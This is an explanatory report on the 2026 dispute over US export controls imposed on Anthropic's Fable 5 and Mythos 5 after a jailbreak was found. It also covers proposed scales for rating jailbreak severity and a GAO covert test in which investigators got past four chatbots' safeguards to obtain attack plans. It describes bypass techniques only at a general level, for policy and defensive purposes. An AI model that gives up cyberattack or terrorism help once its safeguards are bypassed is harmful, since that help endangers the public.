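On Friday morning Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had presented Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". The official did not say what the findings proved. Anthropic could have accepted an NSA finding that the technique worked, since the company disputed how much the technique mattered. But a finding that the technique gave access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities would have meant Anthropic was wrong about the central fact.

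Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". Amodei eventually joined three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. None of the officials Cai and Haslett name on the calls came from the NSA or CAISI, the government's own AI testers.

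The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours", and Axios's government source said the talks had gone on for hours early on Friday. People close to Anthropic say officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat.

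Some of this conflict may come from the two sides describing the same hours differently. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2.30, and Anthropic received the letter at 5.21. An official could truthfully describe the more than four hours between the first call and the order as hours of talks, and an Anthropic executive could describe them as an ultimatum followed by an argument. This does not explain the talks that officials say took place early in the day.

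Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he declined. Sacks's account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained only a demand to pull the model, without details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

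Politico's account lies between these two. It reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Someone who needs an answer within 90 minutes could easily hear a request for more time as a refusal. Amodei could hardly promise to repair a fault that nobody had described to him, although Amazon had already sent his company its findings.

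Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. The letter did not state that goal or give specific details of the security concern.

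Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

### Two descriptions of the same bypass

In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a government recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

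In The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, a White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" and said the details were classified. Sacks thought that anything that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He held the company responsible for fixing it, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court." Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which no known method would allow a developer to build.

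Anthropic and the officials relied on different facts about the jailbreak, and they could both have been right about them. Anthropic judged it by what the model had produced, a few flaws that cheaper models could also find, while officials judged it by the capabilities the safeguards restricted. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws was irrelevant, because even someone who completely broke its safeguards would only gain access to a model that did not surpass that bar.

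The important technical question was therefore whether someone who had got this far could get further. Anthropic published its fullest answer on 30 June, 18 days after the order. It said Amazon's technique had got into the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block, but had not reached the behaviour they were mainly there to stop. This is a coherent answer, like saying that a trespasser has climbed the outer fence but is still a long way from the house. An official might still want an independent tester to confirm Anthropic's claim.

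On 12 June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had read some code and found minor flaws. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, officials who had seen Amazon's report could have noticed that the first public statement omitted the exploit code.

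### What the outside experts said

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She said Anthropic was not paying her. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, she concluded that the researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day and that the model had behaved as it should. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

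Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, although Anthropic eventually used that word. By her own account, the model had refused one version of the task and carried out another, so the researchers got something that the safeguards had blocked. That fits the ordinary definition of a jailbreak. Her better argument was that the safeguards should not have blocked this kind of work.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 100 security experts signed it, according to SC Media, and Kahn's report lists signatories from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and other companies. The experts wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process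 for judging such risks in future.

Many of the signatories defend networks for a living, so they had professional reasons to want the model back. Their knowledge of what defenders need is still the best public evidence of what defenders lost in the shutdown. Their claim that Mythos was not unique is weaker. Kahn notes that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Stamos told The Atlantic that the jailbreak did not appear to have drawn out the abilities that made Mythos famous, which is a narrower and more convincing point.

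The letter also responded to the claim that Fable 5 provided unique uplift, which it said was the justification for the controls. But Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post on 18 June that the government had given no official explanation, and that House members of both parties had written to demand one. Without the evidence behind the order, the experts could show only that the published version of the jailbreak did not justify it.

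### Why the technical argument failed on 12 June

Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos worked against the company. Cai and Haslett report that White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known weakness. Sacks said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

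Anthropic's position was consistent, because a model can be dangerous even if a particular way around its safeguards yields nothing of value. But officials were already familiar with the warning that the model could be dangerous, while the reassurance about the bypass was new and came from the company selling the model. Officials gave this explanation themselves, which is good evidence for it, although they gave it after the decision and had a reason to make Amodei look inconsistent.

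Anthropic's launch statement warned about jailbreaks, but this did not help either. The company meant the warning as honest disclosure of the remaining risk. One administration official treated it as evidence against the company, complaining to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. The statement could have protected the company better if the government had agreed before the launch which kinds of jailbreak it would tolerate.

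Anthropic obviously stood to lose a great deal by withdrawing its best model, because it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Amazon's warning was more believable because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so appeared to be acting against its own interest. Anthropic had the same commercial interest at the end of June, when officials let the model return, but by then the government's own specialists had examined the safeguards, so officials no longer had to rely on the company's word.

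Earlier disputes had also damaged trust. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A newer dispute was over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before Fable 5's shutdown, but a source close to Anthropic says the company withdrew access without any such threat.

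"They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, adding that some officials had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and were now having second thoughts. If those officials had conceded that Amodei might be right about the jailbreak, they would have been taking the same risk on the company again.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision. In his favour, the administration had let Fable 5 launch three days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while OpenAI held daily technical talks with the government. Senator Mark Warner was unconvinced, pointing out in CyberScoop that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. The public evidence shows that Anthropic had little goodwill left when it asked for more time, but not whether officials would have treated another company more gently.

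The jailbreak may have been only part of the government's reason for acting. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, citing one source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. If these reports are right, even a perfect explanation of the jailbreak might have failed, because Amodei was answering only one of the government's concerns.

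Choosing Moussouris to review Amazon's report made matters worse. The administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported, and Chris Krebs, an official whom President Trump had fired in his first term, praised her analysis. Kahn suggests that her involvement may have helped cause the export controls, but Axios reported that she became involved after the models had been shut down. Her role therefore helps explain the bad feeling of the following days, but not the failure of the calls. An expert whom both sides had chosen in advance would have been harder to dismiss, whatever her politics.

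The comparison with other models could also have sounded like a second warning. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models. When Amodei said that other models could do the same thing, he meant to reassure, but he was repeating part of Jassy's warning. The open letter risked the same effect by saying that AI had been producing working attacks at "superhuman levels" since the previous year. An official who had not followed the field might reasonably ask why anyone was allowed to sell such models.

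However, no official is on record as taking it that way. The administration official who spoke to Axios set the comparison aside because the other models were less capable than Mythos. Amodei might have done better to explain how far the jailbreak was from Mythos's dangerous abilities before mentioning GPT-5.5.

The two sides also lacked a common measure of how bad a jailbreak was, a gap that Anthropic described on 30 June. On the calls they could only use words such as "narrow" and "serious", and some of those words could be understood in two ways. Anthropic stressed that the jailbreak was relatively simple, meaning that it had revealed nothing sophisticated. But a listener worried about criminals would consider a simple technique worse than a complicated one because more people can use it. The severity scale that Anthropic later proposed gives a jailbreak a higher score if it takes little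 effort to use.

Agreed terms would have made this confusion less likely, but they would not have settled whether to judge Fable 5 by what the jailbreak had produced or by what else the model could do. They also could not have made officials trust Anthropic's own tests.

Finally, Amodei seems to have offered the officials no action they could take or announce. They had been told of a threat to national security, and accepting his argument would have meant leaving the model online and defending that choice later. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. That claim is easy to make afterwards, and people close to Anthropic deny that the company had such a choice.

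Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. It might have offered something smaller, such as limiting Fable 5 to verified users for a few days while government testers examined the report. Nobody knows whether Bessent would have accepted. But the dispute ended without Anthropic withdrawing its claim that the jailbreak was minor, which suggests that an action mattered more than a better argument.

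### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Lutnick and Cairncross spoke on Saturday 13 June with Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy. By Sunday Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington. Axios reported that officials planned to meet three of them at the Commerce Department on Monday, including Logan Graham, who had testified to Congress in December.

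The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

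The participants had changed along with the subject. A source told Axios that Brown could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behaved under stress. On 12 June, Amodei had asked senior officials to accept a conclusion. In the later meetings, people who could check the details themselves examined the same material. One of Axios's sources rejected the idea that Brown had replaced Amodei, so a change of personality is probably too simple an explanation.

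Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic's first changes were enough. A US official told Axios that the company came to Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, and that CAISI and the NSA then found its changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still fail against one technique.

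The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. An attacker who tries often enough could still get through, but Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help them. The figure covers only this technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a different one.

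Anthropic admitted that, in return, the classifier would flag customers' harmless requests more often during routine programming. This was close to what Moussouris had predicted. In July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The new classifier may have done little to keep Amazon's findings from an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, a blocked user might get the answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier makes more sense as a response to the officials' concern, because it keeps users further from the abilities that only the Mythos models have.

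Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick then wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The public record does not show whether officials formally dropped their demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they accepted a model that did not meet it.

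Swift (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that the restrictions were based on national security concerns. He described them as a step towards objective standards for reviewing the most advanced models across government. Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." Anthropic had meanwhile begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

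## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

In July 2026 Anthropic published its early draft as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. A Washington think tank had already proposed another way to rate jailbreaks, and an industry body followed with its own in November. All three were meant to define terms in advance, so that the next argument about a jailbreak would not depend on how the people on the phone understood "narrow" or "serious".

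### Anthropic's draft

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 25 times as serious as a CJS-2. A minister who saw only the numbers might think it was twice as serious.

To find a jailbreak's level, a scorer rates it on four axes and adds up the scores. For capability gain, also called uplift, the scorer judges how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with security scanners, public attack software and other available models. The top score of 4 is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker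 still needs an expert to pick out the three.

Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks a technique works on, and a technique that works on a single flaw scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A published technique gets the top score, while one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

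Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on a different skill, how good the user must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that helps an experienced hacker but takes hours of careful prompting would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy or famous it is. For any other jailbreak, the total gives a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Anthropic lists some possible reasons for raising it, such as that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or that it becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

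Adding up the scores can give a more serious jailbreak the same total as a milder one, so scorers need a way to adjust the result. A jailbreak with expert-level capability gain that works on only one flaw, takes great skill to use and remains secret scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. A jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis also totals 4. Most people would worry more about the first if the flaw were in software that half the world's banks use. Anthropic lets a scorer raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

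### Why a rating needs a date

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in a free program for keeping logs that developers had built into a huge number of products. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and it finds the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating changes because the tools available to everyone else have improved, even though the model's output is the same.

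An official who finds a CJS-3 rating in last year's files should therefore ask for an updated rating, because the jailbreak may now deserve a lower one even if the developer has done nothing about it.

A jailbreak's rating could also fall because other developers are careless. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* warns that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker "can simply move to the next one", and two of the leading models it covers were cheap to jailbreak. A scorer could count those models, with their safeguards bypassed, among the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak of a better-protected model might then score zero because it adds nothing to those tools. That score would be fair for the one jailbreak, but a government that watched only the ratings could see them fall while dangerous help became easier to get.

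### The CNAS proposal

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks by their universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth but covers more than hacking. CNAS's example is "Do Anything Now", a text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to almost any forbidden request, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sex. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available up to help with severe harms that users could not otherwise cause. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS treats a published prompt as more serious than a published technique, presumably because anyone can copy a prompt.

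Depth, which has no counterpart on Anthropic's scale, describes whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an AI agent. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may be of little use to someone who wants an agent to break into a company's network, which takes many steps. The UK AI Security Institute took longer to jailbreak Fable 5 for agent tasks than for single exchanges.

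CNAS offers no scores and no rule for combining its four criteria, but it is much more specific than Anthropic about who should assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. They would then rate it, inform the rest of the government and decide what could safely be made public. Under this process, a minister would have received test results along with news of the Fable 5 bypass, but the testing would have taken time. CNAS sets no deadline for testing and does not say what officials should do about the model in the meantime.

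The government's response would depend on the severity, but CNAS does not specify which rating calls for which response. Anthropic makes a specific promise only about the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks. It says it will start deploying preliminary measures against these as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Neither specifies a response to jailbreaks in the middle of the scale, where a company and a government are most likely to disagree about what to do.

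### What happened to the score for software flaws

Anthropic took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Companies, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades. It lets people who have never met agree quickly on how serious a flaw is.

Many people have treated a CVSS score as a measure of risk. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 newsletter article, objects that CVSS measures theoretical severity "in a vacuum". A flaw scored 9.8 on a machine that nobody can reach from outside may be less urgent than one scored 6 on a payroll server that criminals are already attacking. The article cites research in which choosing flaws to repair by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random.

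For years the US government used these scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies. According to Resilient Cyber, the government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced that policy with a method that sorts flaws by the decision they call for. Another system estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, this system can give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work, but it also doesn't account for how much a particular machine matters to its owner.

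Anthropic's scale avoids part of this criticism because it includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how likely an attack is. It still leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a different problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

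This objection is strongest for a company whose own agent might be turned against it. It matters less for the danger that worried Washington in June, that a stranger might use a public model to attack someone else, because the stranger chooses the target and nobody can include its defences in a score beforehand. Even so, an official can't tell from a "CJS-4" rating whether anyone has used the jailbreak.

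### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The draft scale rates the bypass behind the June order very differently depending on which account is correct. Anthropic says the bypass produced only what weaker models can produce, while an administration source claimed it gave access to the full abilities of a more advanced model. The ratings for the two accounts are roughly as follows.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
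|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models can do the same | 4: it opens abilities that other models lack |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | High: full abilities cover many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high: the prompting was simple | High, for the same reason |
| Discoverability | Uncertain: private but simple | Fairly high: several companies reportedly found it |
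| Result | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

The two accounts largely agree on how easy the technique was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was "fix this code", which many people might think of. By Anthropic's account, the ease of the technique doesn't affect the rating, because the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there.

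The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, and even a small disagreement about that score can change it. Suppose testers found that Fable 5, once bypassed, located the same flaws as GPT-5.5 but with fewer false alarms. A scorer might reasonably call that a gain of 1 instead of 0. The points for simplicity and discoverability would then count, and the bypass could move up the scale although the evidence had barely changed.

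The scale also requires comparing what a jailbreak yields with what other models provide, a comparison that an administration official had dismissed in the June dispute. A government that adopted the scale would be accepting Anthropic's argument, made on the phone, that a jailbreak is unimportant if it yields only what weaker models provide.

Officials could still argue that the bypass might unlock more than Amazon's researchers had tried. Anthropic scores "the capabilities the jailbreak unblocks", and a few minor flaws in one report do not establish the limit of those capabilities. Testers could check by using the same technique on software with flaws that GPT-5.5 and other public models had failed to find. If Fable 5 found them reliably, Anthropic would have to raise its score from zero, because it says its safeguards should block that kind of discovery. If skilled testers made a serious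 attempt and could not get Fable 5 to find the flaws, the administration's description would be hard to defend.

Outside opinion is a poor substitute for such a test. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was "minor" at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics. It relied on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, and an official would want someone else to check that comparison.

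The CNAS proposal would keep the separate descriptions of the same bypass. Based on Anthropic's account, an official would read that the technique unlocked little but was easy to reproduce. This is more informative than CJS-0, and she would know that many people could quickly use the technique if it turned out to unlock something worse. But it is harder to explain in a phone call, and two officials could read the same description and disagree about whether to act.

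### Who should do the scoring

A developer benefits when a jailbreak of its model gets a low severity score. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI companies to one on which software vendors grade the flaws in their own products, though it notes that some vendors do grade their own. Its author would prefer a scale run by an independent security organisation such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are represented on the project alongside the NSA and NIST, so the companies would not be grading themselves alone.

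Anthropic can reply that a developer knows its model best and can start testing within the hour, and that its rule against lowering the calculated level would stop an executive from overruling an embarrassing result. However, a developer that wanted a low rating could still skew the calculation itself by comparing the jailbreak with an overly generous list of existing tools and scoring the capability gain as zero.

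A developer could also lower the discoverability score by persuading whoever found the jailbreak to keep quiet. Discoverability belongs in the scale because a secret technique is harder for criminals to use. But including it gives the developer two reasons to prefer silence, and the rating may rise as soon as someone publishes the technique.

Confidential reporting works only if researchers have somewhere to report. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argued that outside researchers needed effective channels for reporting their findings to developers. Anthropic had opened a programme for reports about Fable 5 and promised to monitor its most important channels around the clock. A researcher who finds the same weakness in several companies' models would still need a channel at each company.

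CNAS would give the scoring to the government, but government testers may also prefer a particular score. The NSA, which had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out, might have been tempted to score the jailbreak high, much as Anthropic was tempted to score it low. If each side scored the jailbreak separately and published its four numbers, readers could at least see where the two disagreed.

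People outside the dispute would have trouble checking either side's numbers. A CVSS score normally comes with a short code that records the choice made on each criterion, and researchers often publish the details of a flaw once a fix exists. But Amazon's report on Fable 5 is still secret, so an official would have to trust what the company, her own testers or an expert picked by one side told her about the capability gain.

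Secondhand accounts can make a company's claim look better supported than it is. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The figure came from Anthropic, which had credited CAISI only with a general judgement that the safeguards were strong. Similarly, "Anthropic scored this 0" on the CJS could become "this scored 0" by the time it reached a minister.

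The history of CVSS suggests that officials will sometimes act on a number they can't check, and in that case the government relied on the scores too much. In June 2026 officials distrusted Anthropic, and a score of zero from the company might just have annoyed them. A scale would still have helped by making them ask about capability gain before deciding. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained during the dispute that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous. An official who had to score capability gain would need to find out which other models could do the same.

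### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company's cyber classifiers do not screen for most fraud and scams, for example, and the company does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

The axes would be harder to apply to biological weapons. A tester can run attack code against a copy of the target to see whether it works, but nobody could responsibly test a recipe for a pathogen that way. The scorer would have to rely on experts to judge how much the answer added to published knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism's testers showed this is possible by grading answers about weapons against equivalent web searches, but two experts might disagree more often than two runs of a program would.

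Some existing scales cover more subjects but measure something else. 0DIN, a programme that rewards researchers for reporting AI flaws, describes a score from 0 to 10 in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of tested companies whose models are affected makes up 25 percent of the score, and the share of tested models makes up 15 percent. The remaining 60 percent depends on how well the jailbreak transfers between subjects and how dangerous the answers are.

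A jailbreak with full marks for subjects and danger that worked on one of five companies and one of ten models would score 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.6), or about 6.7. If it worked on every model, it would score 10. The score could help a researcher decide which weakness to report first, but an official who read 6.7 as a measure of danger could underestimate a jailbreak that affected only the most capable model on the market. The formula also has no term for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber warns that developers and regulators may each invent their own scale and leave everyone else to translate between them.

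### The industry version of November 2026

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and other large developers, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it also covers cyber jailbreaks and has four axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The scorer rates the jailbreak from zero to three on each axis, then combines the numbers into a final rating from low to critical.

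Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. As in the draft, capability gain matters most and depends on the tools available at the time. For example, getting a model to flood a website with traffic adds little because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless and that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies.

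A jailbroken model gets the top score for capability gain if it performs about as well in a cyberattack as a model without safeguards. Officials feared something close to this in June. With this definition, they could have asked Anthropic whether the bypassed Fable 5 could do what Mythos 5 could do, and had their own testers compare the two.

The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks. Membership of the Forum does not commit developers to publishing their ratings or to taking any particular action when a jailbreak scores high.

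No US agency has publicly adopted either the Forum's framework or Anthropic's draft, although in June Anthropic and the government discussed a joint way of judging jailbreaks. The process CNAS proposed would depend heavily on CAISI, which had no permanent leader in early November.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government write the scale. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would then check that each developer had the safeguards required for its model's level. These levels would apply to models, not jailbreaks, so officials and a developer could agree that a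 model was in the highest category but disagree about whether a particular jailbreak had exposed anything dangerous.

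## The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published the results of its attempts to get AI chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO mostly examines federal agencies, but this time its investigators tested private products without telling the companies. The 61-page report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026. Legislators could reread and quote it, unlike the live demonstrations that spring.

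### Two scenarios and four plans

The investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 according to usage statistics. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill or injure many people, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario so that nobody could match a platform with the one it seemed likely to handle worst. Then they posed as ordinary users and asked for help.

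Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request. The investigators bypassed them using what GAO calls common techniques, and got a plan from every platform in less than 12 hours. They checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander told them the explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

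IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who spoke for the project, told Cybernews that the two bombing platforms were "free of hallucinations". But only those two platforms proposed exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have been thinking of the bomb-making instructions. GAO's own phrase, "largely viable", is a safer description of the plans.

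### What a reader learns from the summary page

GAO summarized its main findings on one page, in a table with a column for each platform, labelled A to D. The table answers seven questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the platform suggested a location, whether it denied requests, and whether the user was able to bypass the guardrails. The questions use everyday verbs, and the table has no attack success rate, which a reader could mistake for a measure of danger. In a minute, a legislator can learn that the products had safeguards, that the safeguards reacted, and that the investigators got round them anyway. House members could not have learned this from the altered models they tried in April.

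However, a yes can cover very different events. One question is whether the platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. A refusal at the start stops the user, at least for a while. But one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, IBTimes UK reports. A real attacker would already have had his plan by then, although the company could still have alerted the police. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

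In the table, GAO also asks whether it could verify that the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". The body of the report is more careful. According to IBTimes UK, the auditors assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and they did not test every instruction.

The table doesn't show how much the investigators contributed. They assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The report's title accurately describes testers using platforms to create plans. GAO is less accurate on the summary page, where it writes that each platform "took less than 12 hours to generate the attack plans". Someone without an investigator's experience might have needed longer, or made a worse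 plan from the same answers. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user.

GAO withheld its prompts and concealed which platform had produced which plan to avoid helping imitators. Walsh told Cybernews there was still "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish. Without those details, a department choosing between the four chatbots can't tell from the report which is hardest to misuse, and no company has to answer for a particular plan. Outsiders also can't judge how much skill the bypasses took, because a "common" technique could be a sentence that anyone can copy or hours of persuasion.

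### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO acknowledges on its website that the information "wasn't new", but writes that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The case for stricter safeguards on chatbots depends on this claim about uplift, because if an attacker could do as well with a search engine, the safeguards would protect few people.

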